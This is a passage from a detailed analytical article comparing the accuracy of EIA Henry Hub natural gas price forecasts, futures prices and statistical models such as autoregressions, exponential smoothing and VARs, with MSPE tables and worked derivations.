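They can also look at futures prices, which are not in the equation. EIA prints futures prices in the same publication. In November 2014, for example, it forecast an average spot price of $3.83 for 2015 and reported that the February 2015 contract was trading at $4.19. EIA also uses the futures market to show the range of likely prices, as in its *Henry Hub natural gas price and NYMEX 95% confidence intervals* (2025). The documentation does not specify how much weight the analysts give to futures when they set the forecast.

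### Accuracy from September 2005 to February 2024

EIA first published a Henry Hub forecast in August 2005. Baumeister and colleagues collected the forecasts from old issues and removed expected inflation, as they did for futures. The table gives the MSPE ratios, with an asterisk for gains significant at the 10% level. The last column divides EIA's ratio by the futures ratio.

| Horizon (months) | EIA | Futures | EIA relative to futures |
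|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.631 | 0.891* | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.136 | 1.068 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 0.796 | 0.941 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.645* | 0.849 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.615* | 0.802* | 0.77 |

At 12 months, EIA's MSPE was 38% lower than that of the no-change forecast (a 22% reduction in RMSE) and 23% lower than that of futures. The significance tests compare each method only with the no-change forecast, so part of EIA's lead over futures could be luck.

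The scores stop at 12 months because that is the furthest ahead that every issue forecasts. Each January, EIA extends the forecast to December of the following year, 23 months ahead. The end date stays fixed until the next January, so the December issue reaches only 12 months ahead. A score at 18 months could use only the January to June issues, so it would cover only prices for July to December.

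### Why the forecast loses at one month and wins at 12

Much of the loss at one month comes from timing. EIA finishes its forecast in the first days of the month. The scores begin in September 2005, one month after the first Henry Hub forecast, so the study evidently treats the August issue as the one-month-ahead forecast for September. The no-change forecast for September uses August's average price, and most of August was still to come when EIA finished its forecast.

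The effect of this delay can be estimated in the same way as the advantage of the last-day forecast. If the daily price is a random walk and EIA repeats the price from about the fifth of the month, the variance of its error *h* months ahead is *h* + 1/6, compared with *h* − 1/3 for a forecast that repeats the monthly average. The expected MSPE ratio is therefore 1.75 at one month and 1.19 at three. EIA's actual ratios were a little better, at 1.63 and 1.14, so old information is enough to explain both losses. Someone who reads the STEO on the day it comes out does not yet know that month's average price either, so for that reader the one-month score makes the forecast look worse than it is.

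At 12 months, the same delay adds only about 4% to the expected squared error. The bigger problem with the no-change forecast is that it carries price spikes forward. EIA's equation removes more than half of any departure from the normal level within two months, and analysts who know that a freeze or an outage is temporary will probably also forecast a return toward normal. Seasonal terms may help EIA at six and nine months, but they cannot explain its gain at 12.

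EIA's lead over futures at these horizons is more impressive given the timing, because the futures forecasts used prices from the whole month.

### Why futures did better from 1998 to 2003

Futures did better than the STEO in an earlier paper by Wong-Parodi, Dale and Lekov of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *Comparing Price Forecast Accuracy of Natural Gas Models and Futures Markets*. They compared futures prices with the quarterly forecasts for the next two years in each January STEO from 1998 to 2003. Futures had an average error of −$0.23 per thousand cubic feet, with a standard deviation of $1.22, and the STEO had an average error of −$0.52, with a standard deviation of $1.36. Both were too low on average. The paper's abstract omits the minus sign from the futures figure.

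An average error measures bias rather than accuracy, because misses in opposite directions cancel out. But the paper lists every error, and the squared errors give the same ranking, with the STEO's MSPE about 40% larger than that of futures. One table gives the actual price for the first quarter of 2003 as $1.48, while another gives $5.48. The lower figure is an error that makes both methods look about $3 too high when they were about $1 too low. Correcting it changes the average errors to about −0.31 for futures and −0.61 for the STEO, so the average error for futures is still smaller.

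Six January forecasts are very little evidence, and the one from January 2002 accounts for more than half of the gap in squared error. EIA forecast prices of $1.92 to $2.22 for that year, while futures had averaged $3.03 to $3.38 in the preceding quarter. The actual price rose from $2.36 in the first quarter to $3.60 in the fourth, and to about $5 in 2003.

Wong-Parodi and colleagues also scored both methods against the average US wellhead price rather than the Henry Hub price. The Henry Hub price is usually higher because it includes the cost of processing and transport. Futures were therefore biased upward relative to the wellhead price, an advantage in a period when forecasts were generally too low. However, the futures prices came from the last quarter of the previous year, so futures were more accurate despite reflecting older information.

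The results most likely differ because of what happened to prices. Ryan's *A Comparison of Natural Gas Spot Price Linear Regression Forecasting Models* (2001) reproduces the spot price equation that EIA used around 2000. It worked much like the later one, with a coefficient of 0.76 on last month's price, but EIA had estimated it on data from 1992 onward, when gas was cheap. It implied a normal price of about $1.96 per MMBtu, and the published forecasts were close to that level. In January 2000, EIA forecast prices between $2.16 and $2.42 for every quarter of 2000 and 2001, but gas cost about $5 by the end of 2000.

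A method that assumes prices will return to normal does badly when the normal price itself rises, as it did in those years. After 2005, gas prices spiked several times and fell back each time, which suited EIA's approach, so its better scores since then don't necessarily mean that its forecasters improved.

### Forecasts for 2022 to 2026 and what followed

The next table compares some recent forecasts with the outcomes, in dollars per MMBtu. The no-change forecast here is the average price for the last full month before EIA published, which is closer to what EIA knew at the time. Actual prices are averages of EIA's monthly figures, except for 2026. That year's average of $3.37 is an estimate from November's STEO and includes a forecast for the end of the year.

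| STEO issue | Period forecast | EIA | No-change | Actual | EIA's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 2022 | 3.79 | 3.76 | 6.42 | −2.63 | −2.66 |
| January 2022 | 2023 | 3.63 | 3.76 | 2.54 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| August 2022 | 2023 | 5.10 | 7.28 | 2.54 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| November 2022 | November 2022 to March 2023 | 6.09 | 5.66 | 3.79 | 2.30 | 1.87 |
| November 2022 | 2023 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 3.12 |
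| January 2025 | 2025 | 3.14 | 3.01 | 3.53 | −0.39 | −0.52 |
| January 2025 | 2026 | 3.97 | 3.01 | 3.37 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 3.79 | 4.13 | 3.53 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 4.16 | 4.13 | 3.37 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| July 2025 | 2026 | 4.41 | 3.02 | 3.37 | 1.04 | −0.35 |
| November 2025 | 2026 | 4.00 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| January 2026 | 2026 | 3.46 | 4.26 | 3.37 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
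| February 2026 | 2026 | 4.30 | 7.72 | 3.37 | 0.93 | 4.35 |

In January 2022, EIA forecast almost no change in the price, so when the price surged, its error was as large as the no-change forecast's. Its forecasts for the second half of that year moved with the market price. In July, with an export terminal at Freeport, Texas, out of service, EIA expected an average of $5.97. The daily price rose by almost 50% during July, and in August EIA raised the forecast to $7.54. The actual average was about $6.77. In September, after gas had averaged $8.80 in August, EIA forecast about $9 for the fourth quarter (Fuels Market News, 2022), but the actual average was about $5.55.

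EIA did better on 2023, although its forecasts were still far too high. In August 2022 it expected the price to fall from July's level to $5.10, but the actual fall was more than twice as large. By November its forecast for 2023 was $5.46 (COMPRESSORtech2, 2022), close to October's average price of $5.66. EIA's November forecast for the winter, $6.09, was less accurate than the no-change forecast.

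The year 2025 began with a cold snap. The daily price reached $9.86 on January 17, and the month averaged $4.13 (COMPRESSORtech2, *EIA raises natural gas price expectations*). EIA raised its forecast for the year from $3.14 to $3.79 (Rigzone, *USA EIA Boosts Henry Hub Natural Gas Price Forecasts*, 2025) and had raised it to $4.27 by April (Rigzone, *USA EIA Cuts Henry Hub Natural Gas Price Forecast for 2025*, 2025). Given first-quarter prices, the April forecast implied an average of about $4.31 for the remaining nine months, but the actual average was $3.32. A forecast that repeated March's price of $4.12 would also have been too high, but by less.

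EIA's forecasts for 2026 were high throughout 2025. The highest in the table was $4.41 in July, reported in Rigzone's *USA EIA Cuts Henry Hub Gas Price Forecast for 2025, 2026*, and EIA (2025) still expected $4.00 in November. All four forecasts in the table made in 2025 were further from the likely outcome than the no-change forecast, though February's was only 3 cents further.

In January 2026, EIA lowered its forecast of the average Henry Hub spot price in 2026 to $3.46 and published its first forecast for 2027, $4.59. EIA expected gas exports and power stations to increase demand faster than producers could increase supply in 2027 (Marcellus Drilling News, *EIA Jan. STEO Predicts HH Spot Price Avg $3.46 2026, $4.59 2027*, 2026).

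EIA's forecast of $3.46 for 2026 looks accurate partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Winter Storm Fern, which nobody could have foreseen when EIA finished the forecast, pushed January's average price to $7.72. For the annual average to be $3.37, gas has to average just under $3.00 over the other 11 months, so without the storm the forecast would have been clearly too high.

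After the storm, EIA raised its 2026 forecast to about $4.30 and lowered its 2027 forecast to almost $4.40. It expected stocks at the end of March to be 8% below its previous forecast, but also expected more drilling to bring prices down.

That February forecast and the one for 2023 made in August 2022 account for all of EIA's advantage in the table. Across the 13 comparisons, EIA's squared errors sum to about half of the no-change total. Without those two forecasts, the sums are almost equal, at 24.6 for EIA and 24.1 for the no-change forecast. This fits the longer record, in which EIA's advantage is largest just after a price spike. But the table covers only a few price episodes, and several rows share the same outcome, so it is much weaker evidence of EIA's accuracy than the scores for 2005 to 2024.

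EIA's price forecast for 2027 has fallen a long way since January. It was $3.59 in April (S&P Global, 2026) and $3.18 in May (Rigzone, *USA EIA Lowers Henry Hub Price Forecast for 2026, 2027*, 2026). By July it had risen to $3.49 (Rigzone, *USA EIA Raises Henry Hub Price Forecast for 2026, 2027*, 2026). In August, EIA cut it to $3.31 and lowered its forecast for the quarter already under way by 50 cents (Marcellus Drilling News, *EIA August STEO*, 2026).

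In the latest issue, published on November 10, 2026, EIA forecasts an average of $2.88 for 2027, which is 37% below January's figure. It now expects production to grow faster than demand, the opposite of what it expected in January. It also assumes that November will have 13% fewer heating degree days than the ten-year average, which leaves more gas in storage.

The US price has stayed low since the conflict between the United States and Iran began on February 28, even though the European benchmark rose from an average of $11.27 in February to $28.51 in October. The 2027 outcome won't be known for more than a year, but if the latest forecast is right, January's forecast of $4.59 will have been $1.71 too high, and a no-change forecast of $4.26, the December 2025 price, will have been $1.38 too high.

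EIA is also replacing the model behind these forecasts. It built the current one about 25 years ago and plans to finish a new one in 2027, according to Oilfield Technology's *EIA launches STEO modernisation; revises natural gas forecast on cold snap*. The accuracy scores since 2005 may therefore be a less reliable guide to forecasts from the new model.

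## Forecasts from past prices alone

Much of EIA's price equation pulls the price back toward a normal level, which a forecaster can do from past prices alone. Baumeister and colleagues tested ten methods that use only past prices to forecast the real Henry Hub price. The best cut the MSPE by about 20% at horizons of a year or more, which was less than futures achieved at 12 months but more than they achieved at 24. Two others were less accurate than the no-change forecast at every horizon. They differed from the best mainly in their assumption about whether price shocks ever fade.

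### Why a return to the average beats no change

The simplest model in which shocks fade is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

p(t) = m + r × [p(t−1) − m] + e(t)

Here p is the logarithm of the price, m is its long-run average and e(t) is the month's unpredictable shock. The persistence r is the share of any gap between the price and its average that is still there a month later. If r is 1, the average drops out and the price is a random walk. If r is below 1, a share r^h of the gap remains after *h* months, so the forecast is

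m + r^h × [p(t) − m]

With r = 0.97, 69% of the gap in log price remains after 12 months and 48% after 24. If gas costs $8.00 and the long-run average is $4.00, the forecast is $6.47 for a year ahead and $5.58 for two years ahead. The no-change forecast is $8.00 for both.

To calculate the size of the gain, suppose the forecaster knows r and m, and let V be the variance of the gap. The gap h months from now is the sum of what remains of today's gap, which has variance r^(2h) × V, and the effect of new shocks. The total variance is still V, so the new shocks contribute V × (1 − r^(2h)).

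The AR(1) forecast misses only the new shocks, so that is its MSPE. The no-change forecast misses the same shocks and also the part of today's gap that closes, which has variance V × (1 − r^h)². Its MSPE is therefore

V × (1 − r^(2h)) + V × (1 − r^h)² = 2V × (1 − r^h)

Because 1 − r^(2h) equals (1 − r^h) × (1 + r^h), dividing the first MSPE by the second gives

MSPE ratio = (1 + r^h) / 2

The ratio is 1 for a random walk. For any lower r, it falls toward one half as the horizon lengthens. Far enough ahead, the AR(1) forecast is the average price, and its MSPE is V. The no-change forecast has an MSPE of 2V because it adds today's gap from the average, which no longer helps predict the price at that horizon.

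The table compares this formula with the ratios that Baumeister and colleagues measured for an AR(1).

| Horizon (months) | Formula with r = 0.97 | Measured, February 1997 to February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| 6 | 0.916 | 0.900 |
| 9 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| 12 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 18 | 0.789 | 0.843 |
| 24 | 0.741 | 0.871 |

### Why the gain shrinks after 15 months

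With a persistence of 0.97, the formula reproduces the measured scores almost exactly at one and three months. From six to 12 months, the real forecasts did slightly better than the formula predicts, and at longer horizons they did much worse. The measured gain peaked at 16% around 15 months and had shrunk to 13% by 24 months, where the formula gives 26%.

Part of the shortfall must be estimation error, since a real forecaster doesn't know r or m. Least squares, the usual method, tends to underestimate r when the true value is close to 1. If the true value is 0.97 and the forecaster uses 0.95, the ratio rises by about 0.04 at 12 months and 0.03 at 24. A wrong average raises the ratio more at long horizons, where the forecast relies on it more. If the assumed average is off by half a standard deviation of the price gap, the ratio rises by 0.04 at 12 months and 0.06 at 24. But either error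 would also raise the 12-month ratio above the formula's 0.847, and the measured ratio is below it.

A long-run average that changes over time fits the pattern better. The level to which gas prices return has shifted more than once, most obviously when shale drilling made gas cheap. A shift after the forecast date adds about the same squared error to both methods, which moves the ratio of their errors toward 1, and a longer horizon allows more time for such a shift. If the shift comes before the forecast date, the model predicts a return to an outdated average.

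Slow shifts in the average also make the price look more persistent than its spikes are. EIA's equation covers just six years, and its coefficient of 0.66 would give a ratio of 0.50 at 12 months in the formula. A model fitted to several decades uses one coefficient for both brief spikes and lasting shifts, and that coefficient is near 0.97.

The mean-reversion rule of Haag and colleagues gives a separate check. They regressed the price change over *h* months on the change over the previous *h* months. If the price followed an AR(1) with monthly coefficient *r*, the slope would be −(1 − r^h)/2, which for r = 0.97 is −0.04 at three months, −0.08 at six and −0.15 at 12. Their full-sample estimates for gas since 2005 were −0.01, −0.22 and −0.29. Price changes hardly reversed over three months, but over six and 12 months they reversed about two to three times as strongly as the AR(1) implies.

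They also tried the opposite rule, which assumes that the price will keep changing as it has. Their ratios imply that, for gas, this rule's RMSE was 18% to 146% larger than the no-change forecast's, depending on the horizon and the slope of the futures curve.

The scoring method may also have helped the AR(1). Baumeister and colleagues estimated the model on log prices but scored it in dollars, which gives the most weight to months when gas was expensive or had recently been expensive. In those months, predicting a fall in price made forecasts more accurate.

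### How many past months to use

An autoregression can include more than one past price:

p(t) = c + a₁ × p(t−1) + a₂ × p(t−2) + … + aₖ × p(t−k) + e(t)

Twelve lags are a common choice for monthly data, partly because they include the price from the same month a year earlier, but they were too many for gas. At the 12-month horizon, the AR(12) had a ratio of 1.001, so it lost all of the AR(1)'s gain. The first forecasts used 253 months of data to estimate 13 coefficients, each with some error. Forecasting a year ahead also requires feeding each month's forecast back into the equation to get the next one, so the errors build up.

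One remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls the estimated coefficients toward a simple benchmark. It lowered the 12-month ratio of the 12-lag model to 0.937, still well above the AR(1)'s. A better remedy was to use fewer lags. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) chooses the number of lags that makes

T × ln(s²) + 2k

as small as possible, where T is the number of months, s² is the model's average squared error within the sample and k is the number of coefficients. An extra lag always lowers s², and the second term is the penalty it has to earn back. Baumeister and colleagues let the criterion choose afresh every month, with a maximum of six lags. The ratio was 0.827 at 12 months and 0.844 at 24, both a little better than the AR(1). With so few coefficients, shrinkage made almost no difference.

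An autoregressive moving-average model, ARMA(1,1), instead adds last month's shock to the AR(1):

p(t) = c + r × p(t−1) + e(t) + b × e(t−1)

If b is negative, part of each shock disappears after one month and the rest fades at the rate r, which seems to suit gas because its price spikes are short. The ARMA(1,1) was still no better than the AR(1) at 12 months, with a ratio of 0.843, and its ratio at 24 months was 0.915.

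The next table gives the main results over the full period. An asterisk marks gains significant at the 10% level, but the team tested significance only for exponential smoothing. IMA and ARIMA models assume that shocks have permanent effects.

| Horizon (months) | AR(12) | AR, lags chosen by AIC | ARMA(1,1) | IMA(1) | ARIMA(1,1) | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.076 | 1.043 | 1.019 | 1.049 | 1.049 | 2.120 |
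| 3 | 1.071 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 1.042 | 1.038 | 1.257 |
| 6 | 1.031 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 1.055 | 1.040 | 0.941 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 1.083 | 1.060 | 0.819* |
| 12 | 1.001 | 0.827 | 0.843 | 1.099 | 1.073 | 0.798* |
| 18 | 0.987 | 0.830 | 0.874 | 1.141 | 1.106 | 0.808* |
| 24 | 0.966 | 0.844 | 0.915 | 1.190 | 1.175 | 0.782* |

None of these methods is worth using one month ahead. Even the AR(1), the best of the ten at that horizon, had almost 50% more squared error than a forecast that repeated the last daily price.

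### Models that assume a unit root

Statisticians say that a series has a unit root when its shocks never fade, as in an AR(1) with r = 1. The usual way to handle such a series is to model its changes and then add up the predicted changes to get the price. An ARMA model of changes is an ARIMA model, where the "I" stands for "integrated". The simplest version in the study, the IMA(1), is

p(t) − p(t−1) = c + e(t) + b × e(t−1)

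Both models of this type did worse than the no-change forecast at every horizon. Because the no-change forecast also assumes a unit root, comparing the IMA(1) with the ARMA(1,1) is a better test of that assumption. The IMA(1) is essentially an ARMA(1,1) with r fixed at 1, and fixing r raised the 12-month ratio from 0.843 to 1.099.

The losses also grow with the horizon, with ratios climbing to 1.19. This suggests that the estimated models included a trend, the constant c, and extrapolated it for two years. Without a trend, a unit-root model of this kind predicts nearly the same price for every future month, so its forecasts should stay close to the no-change forecast.

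If the daily gas price were a random walk, averaging it over each month would give successive monthly changes a correlation of 0.25. An IMA(1) could use this correlation to reduce the one-month MSPE by about 7%. Instead, the IMA(1) raised it by 5%, which is further evidence that the daily gas price is not a random walk.

Baumeister, Kilian and Lee (2016) found in *Inside the Crystal Ball* that both ARIMA models and the ARMA(1,1) also did worse than the no-change forecast for the US retail price of gasoline. They note that a standard test could not rule out a unit root in the gasoline price. With a few decades of data, such tests have little power to distinguish an autoregressive coefficient of 0.97 from 1, although the difference greatly affects a forecast a year ahead.

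Chinn and Coibion reported even larger losses from ARIMA models of gas futures prices. In forecasts for 2003 to 2012, the RMSE ratios were 1.32 at three months, 1.27 at six and 1.19 at 12, which correspond to MSPE ratios of 1.74, 1.61 and 1.42. The losses at three and six months are statistically significant. If these models were fitted to price changes, as ARIMA models usually are, this is a second sign that assuming a unit root reduces accuracy, though a weaker one because there is no matching model without a unit root. The random walk also assumes a unit root and did far better, so much of the loss probably came from the ARIMA models' extra coefficients. Of the 14 commodities studied, only gold had an ARIMA forecast that beat the random walk, and only at 12 months.

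### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing forecasts the same price for every future month, using a weighted average of all past prices instead of the latest price alone. Older months count for less in the average. Baumeister and colleagues used a weight of 0.8, but the forecast depends heavily on whether that weight applies to the newest price or to the previous average. Under the convention in TIBCO's *Exponential Smoothing*, a software manual, it would apply to the newest price, and the forecast would be close to the no-change forecast.

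The gas study took its weight from *Inside the Crystal Ball*, where the formula is

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × latest price

with all prices in logarithms. The latest month therefore gets a weight of only 20%, the month before gets 16%, and the last 12 months together get 93%. The one-month score confirms this reading. If monthly prices followed a random walk, smoothing would have a one-month MSPE ratio of 2.78 with a weight of 0.2 on the latest price, and 1.04 with a weight of 0.8. The measured ratio was 2.12.

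Smoothing limits the effect of a brief spike, such as the one in January 2026. If the smoothed price was $3.40 at the end of December, January's average of $7.72 raised it only to 3.40 × (7.72 ÷ 3.40)^0.2, or about $4.01. The February average of $3.62 and the April average of $2.77 were both much closer to $4.01 than to $7.72. When the price moves to a new level and stays there, smoothing makes the forecast less accurate, because after three months the forecast has moved only about half the distance to the new level.

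Smoothing improved forecasts at horizons of a year or more, reducing the MSPE by 20% at 12 months and 22% at 24 months. These reductions are significant at the 5% level from 12 months onward. From 15 months onward, smoothing was also more accurate than futures, and its MSPE was 12% lower than theirs at 24 months. The smoothing weight came from earlier work on other data, so it was not chosen to fit the gas results.

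Smoothing works best when the latest price contains a temporary disturbance and the underlying level drifts. It averages out the disturbance and follows the level within about a year, whereas forecasts from an autoregression estimated on data since 1976 keep returning to an average of the whole period. Slow mean reversion in the price cannot explain smoothing's success. If the log price followed an AR(1) with r = 0.97, smoothing would have a ratio of about 1.05 at 12 months and 0.98 at 24, compared with the actual 0.80 and 0.78.

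The record over time fits this explanation. In forecasts 24 months ahead, the autoregression with lags chosen by the AIC started well, lost much of its advantage in the middle of the period and recovered by the end. The gain from smoothing stayed roughly constant.

Smoothing followed the same pattern for gasoline, with poor forecasts at one and three months and MSPE reductions of 8 to 22% at longer horizons. Baumeister, Kilian and Lee found that the results there did not depend much on the exact weight. They also found that smoothing could not predict whether the gasoline price would rise or fall at any horizon. Its advantage came from avoiding large errors, so it may be of little use to someone who only needs the direction.

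A related model of theirs splits the gasoline price into a permanent and a temporary part and lets the volatility of each change over time, which in effect adjusts the amount of smoothing. It reduced the MSPE by up to 22% for gasoline, but the main natural gas results do not include it.

### Models with changing coefficients

If the average price and the size of its swings change, a model whose coefficients change with them might seem the obvious improvement. Gao, Hou and Nguyen (2020), in *Forecasting natural gas prices using highly flexible time-varying parameter models*, tried 19 variations on a plain autoregression of the nominal Henry Hub price. They varied three features:

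- The coefficients could stay fixed, drift a little every month, or jump between a few regimes.
- The volatility of the shocks could do the same.
- The shocks could follow a normal distribution or one with fatter tails, which allows for more extreme months.

Some models combined the two kinds of change, for example by pairing coefficients that jump with volatility that drifts. The team made forecasts one, three, six and nine months ahead for January 1995 to May 2019. They scored each model by dividing its mean absolute error by that of the plain autoregression. The mean absolute error gives price spikes less weight than the MSPE does.

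No model did consistently better. The best ratio was 1.00 at one month and 0.96 at nine months. The 0.96 came from a model with fixed coefficients and fixed volatility, whose only new feature was fat-tailed shocks. Letting the coefficients drift raised the error by 9 to 12% at nine months. When both the coefficients and the volatility could jump between regimes, the nine-month ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.87.

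One likely reason is a shortage of data. The sample began in January 1992, so the first forecasts rested on three years of prices, far too few to identify separate regimes or tell drift from noise. The coefficients also changed little. Gao and colleagues fitted one of the more flexible models to the whole period and found that the persistence of the US price stayed roughly constant until about 2017.

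The volatility fluctuated widely in the 2000s and settled down after 2010, a change attributed to the growth of shale gas. Knowing this helps a forecaster judge how wide the range of likely prices is, but helps little in locating its middle. Accordingly, models with drifting volatility and fixed coefficients predicted the whole range of outcomes slightly better than the plain autoregression at all four horizons, but their central forecasts improved by at most 2%.

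These ratios are not comparable with those of Baumeister and colleagues, because the benchmark is an autoregression and the models do not include a no-change forecast. A model that only matched the autoregression could still have beaten the random walk, if the autoregression did.

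## Models of production, storage and demand

A forecast based only on past prices leaves out how much gas is in storage, how many rigs are drilling and how busy factories are. Baumeister and colleagues tested whether adding this information helps, using vector autoregressions (VARs), models in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Over the full 27 years, their best VAR cut the MSPE by 24% at 12 months, as much as futures did. But an AR(1), which uses only the price, achieved two thirds of that reduction.

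### How a VAR produces a 12-month forecast

A VAR with one lag is

y(t) = c + A × y(t−1) + e(t)

where y(t) is the list of all the variables in month t, c is a list of constants, A is a grid of coefficients with one row for each variable, and e(t) is the month's shocks. A forecaster estimates c and A from past data and enters the latest figures to get a forecast for next month. Entering that forecast gives the month after, and so on. Nobody knows the future shocks, so the forecaster sets them to zero. After twelve rounds, the price in the list is the 12-month forecast.

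A version with two variables and invented coefficients shows what this adds to an AR(1):

price gap(t) = 0.95 × price gap(t−1) − 0.10 × storage gap(t−1)

storage gap(t) = 0.03 × price gap(t−1) + 0.85 × storage gap(t−1)

Both gaps are log differences from normal. In the first equation, low stocks raise next month's price, as they do in EIA's equation. In the second, a high price helps stocks recover because users burn less gas. Suppose gas costs its normal $4.00 but stocks are 18% below normal, a log gap of −0.20.

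| Months ahead | Storage gap | Price gap | Price forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.200 | 0.000 | $4.00 |
| 1 | −0.170 | 0.020 | $4.08 |
| 2 | −0.144 | 0.036 | $4.15 |
| 3 | −0.121 | 0.049 | $4.20 |
| 6 | −0.070 | 0.071 | $4.29 |
| 12 | −0.017 | 0.074 | $4.31 |

An AR(1) would forecast $4.00 for every month, because the price is already at its average. The VAR's forecast rises by 8% over the year, although the storage gap has almost closed by the end of the year. The VAR also forecasts its own storage figures, whereas EIA's price equation takes them from a separate part of the model.

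### The six variables in the baseline model

The baseline VAR contains the logarithm of the real Henry Hub price and five other variables.

Dry gas production is the output of gas and oil wells after processing has removed the liquids. Output from existing wells depends mostly on geology. *What Drives Drilling Up and Prices Down?* (Winkler, 2023) cites a study of Wyoming wells in which a 10% higher price raised output by only about 0.3%. Current production is therefore a good guide to production over the next few months.

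Producers respond to prices mainly by drilling, so the second variable is the number of rigs drilling for gas. A new well is profitable only if the price holds up after drilling, so Winkler treats the rig count as an indicator of the industry's expectations. But the count lags decisions to drill by about three months, because permits, engineering and contracts come first. From 2004, large companies also rented rigs on long contracts, which for a time weakened the link between the count and current decisions. The count also excludes rigs drilling for oil, although oil wells produce gas too.

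The third variable is working gas, the part of the gas in underground storage that companies can withdraw. In theory, low stocks could point to a rise or a fall in the price. They leave less gas for the next cold spell, but traders know this and may already have bid the price up, in which case it could fall as companies refill storage. Good evidence shows that storage affects how the price moves. *Estimating the Competitive Storage Model* (2017) found that a model of traders storing gas for later sale fitted past Henry Hub prices better than an AR(1) did, even one with changing volatility. Other research, summarized in Anderl and Caporale's *Expectations and Speculation in the US Natural Gas Market* (2026), found that shocks move the price more when stocks are low. A standard VAR cannot reproduce this, because its coefficients are the same whatever the level of stocks.

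Capacity utilization, the share of industrial capacity in use, represents the state of the economy. Factories burn gas as fuel and turn it into fertilizer and other chemicals. Winkler attributes more of the 85% fall in the gas price between June 2008 and April 2012 to weak demand than to growing supply, despite the shale boom. Baumeister and colleagues preferred capacity utilization to other measures because the pandemic distorted it least. A broad activity index from the Chicago Federal Reserve worked equally well. Industrial production was slightly better at short horizons but raised the MSPE by up to 7% at two years.

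The last variable is an official index of how much energy households need for heating and cooling, given the temperature. Replacing it with other weather measures made almost no difference, although *The informativeness of temperature data to forecast natural gas prices in real-time* (2020) reports that adding a temperature index made VARs of the Henry Hub price significantly more accurate.

Publication delays matter a great deal in a one-lag VAR because the forecast starts from the latest month alone. At the end of a month, the figures for production, storage, capacity utilization and the temperature index are not yet out, so four of the six starting values are estimates. The temperature estimate is a ten-year average, so it mostly reflects the time of year, and an unusual cold spell in the month just ended can affect the forecast only through the price and the rig count. The team estimated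 capacity utilization by exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.95. If that weight works as it does in their price forecasts, the newest reading counts for only 5%, and the estimate would barely change at the start of a recession. A forecaster today could estimate storage better by using EIA's weekly reports.

### Why one lag beat twelve

The table gives the MSPE ratios for the baseline model with production, rigs and storage in log-levels. "Shrunk" marks the versions estimated with Bayesian shrinkage (BVARs), and "AIC" marks the versions that use the Akaike criterion to select up to six lags each month.

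| Horizon (months) | 12 lags | 12 lags, shrunk | AIC | AIC, shrunk | 1 lag | 1 lag, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.169 | 1.035 | 1.110 | 1.006 | 0.970 | 0.969 |
| 3 | 1.078 | 1.029 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| 6 | 1.305 | 1.122 | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| 9 | 1.525 | 1.198 | 0.881 | 0.827 | 0.794 | 0.804 |
| 12 | 1.857 | 1.228 | 0.870 | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.766 |
| 18 | 1.677 | 1.282 | 0.906 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.785 |
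| 24 | 1.432 | 1.343 | 0.918 | 0.883 | 0.851 | 0.850 |

With the same six variables, the one-lag VAR was the most accurate VAR 12 months ahead, while the 12-lag VAR had almost twice the squared error of the no-change forecast. The 12-lag model overfits. Each of its equations has 73 coefficients (12 lags of six variables and a constant), compared with seven in the one-lag model, and is estimated at first on only 253 months of data, so it fits many chance patterns that do not recur.

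By a standard approximation, estimating k coefficients from T months of data raises the expected squared error one month ahead by a share of about k/T. Averaged over the growing sample, the increase is about 19% for the 12-lag model, which has 73 coefficients, and 2% for the one-lag model, which has seven. If the extra lags contained no useful information, the 12-lag model's squared error should therefore have been about 17% higher than the one-lag model's. It was 21% higher one month ahead. At 12 months it was nearly two and a half times the one-lag model's, because each month's forecast error carries into the next month's forecast.

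Entering production, rigs and storage as monthly growth rates reduced the 12-lag model's errors, giving a ratio of 1.213 at 12 months. Levels can drift far over the years, and small errors in a large model's coefficients can give its forecasts a false trend. With one lag, however, levels did better than growth rates from three to 18 months ahead. At 12 months the ratio was 0.758 for levels and 0.799 for growth rates. A 10% fall in stocks during January means little unless we know whether they were high or low to begin with, and a growth rate omits that. At 24 months growth rates did slightly better, with a ratio of 0.836.

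Bayesian shrinkage is another way to limit overfitting. For a single coefficient it works like this:

shrunk coefficient = w × estimate + (1 − w) × benchmark

w = v² / (v² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the estimate, and v is how far the forecaster thinks the true value could be from the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is zero, v is 0.10 and the data give an estimate of 0.30. If the standard error is 0.20, w is 0.2 and the coefficient shrinks to 0.06. If the standard error is 0.03, w is 0.92 and the coefficient shrinks only to about 0.28.

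The 12-lag model has 73 coefficients per equation, many with large standard errors, and shrinkage pulls those most of the way to the benchmark. This cut the model's 12-month ratio from 1.213 to 0.863 with growth rates and from 1.857 to 1.228 with levels. In the model with seven coefficients per equation, the data determine each coefficient fairly well, so shrinkage has little to correct. It raised that model's 12-month ratio slightly, from 0.758 to 0.766.

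Shrinkage may have failed to fix the 12-lag model in levels because of how the team chose its strength. They chose the strength that made the observed data most probable under the model, which in effect favors accurate forecasts one month ahead. At that horizon the shrunk model was only 3.5% worse than the no-change forecast, but a strength that works for one month can still leave errors that build up over twelve.

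### What the fundamentals add to the price

The one-lag VAR's price equation reduces to an AR(1) when the coefficients on the other five variables are zero. Comparing the two models therefore isolates the contribution of those variables.

| Horizon (months) | AR(1) | One-lag VAR | VAR relative to AR(1) | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | 0.970 | 0.98 | 2.120 |
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.97 | 1.257 |
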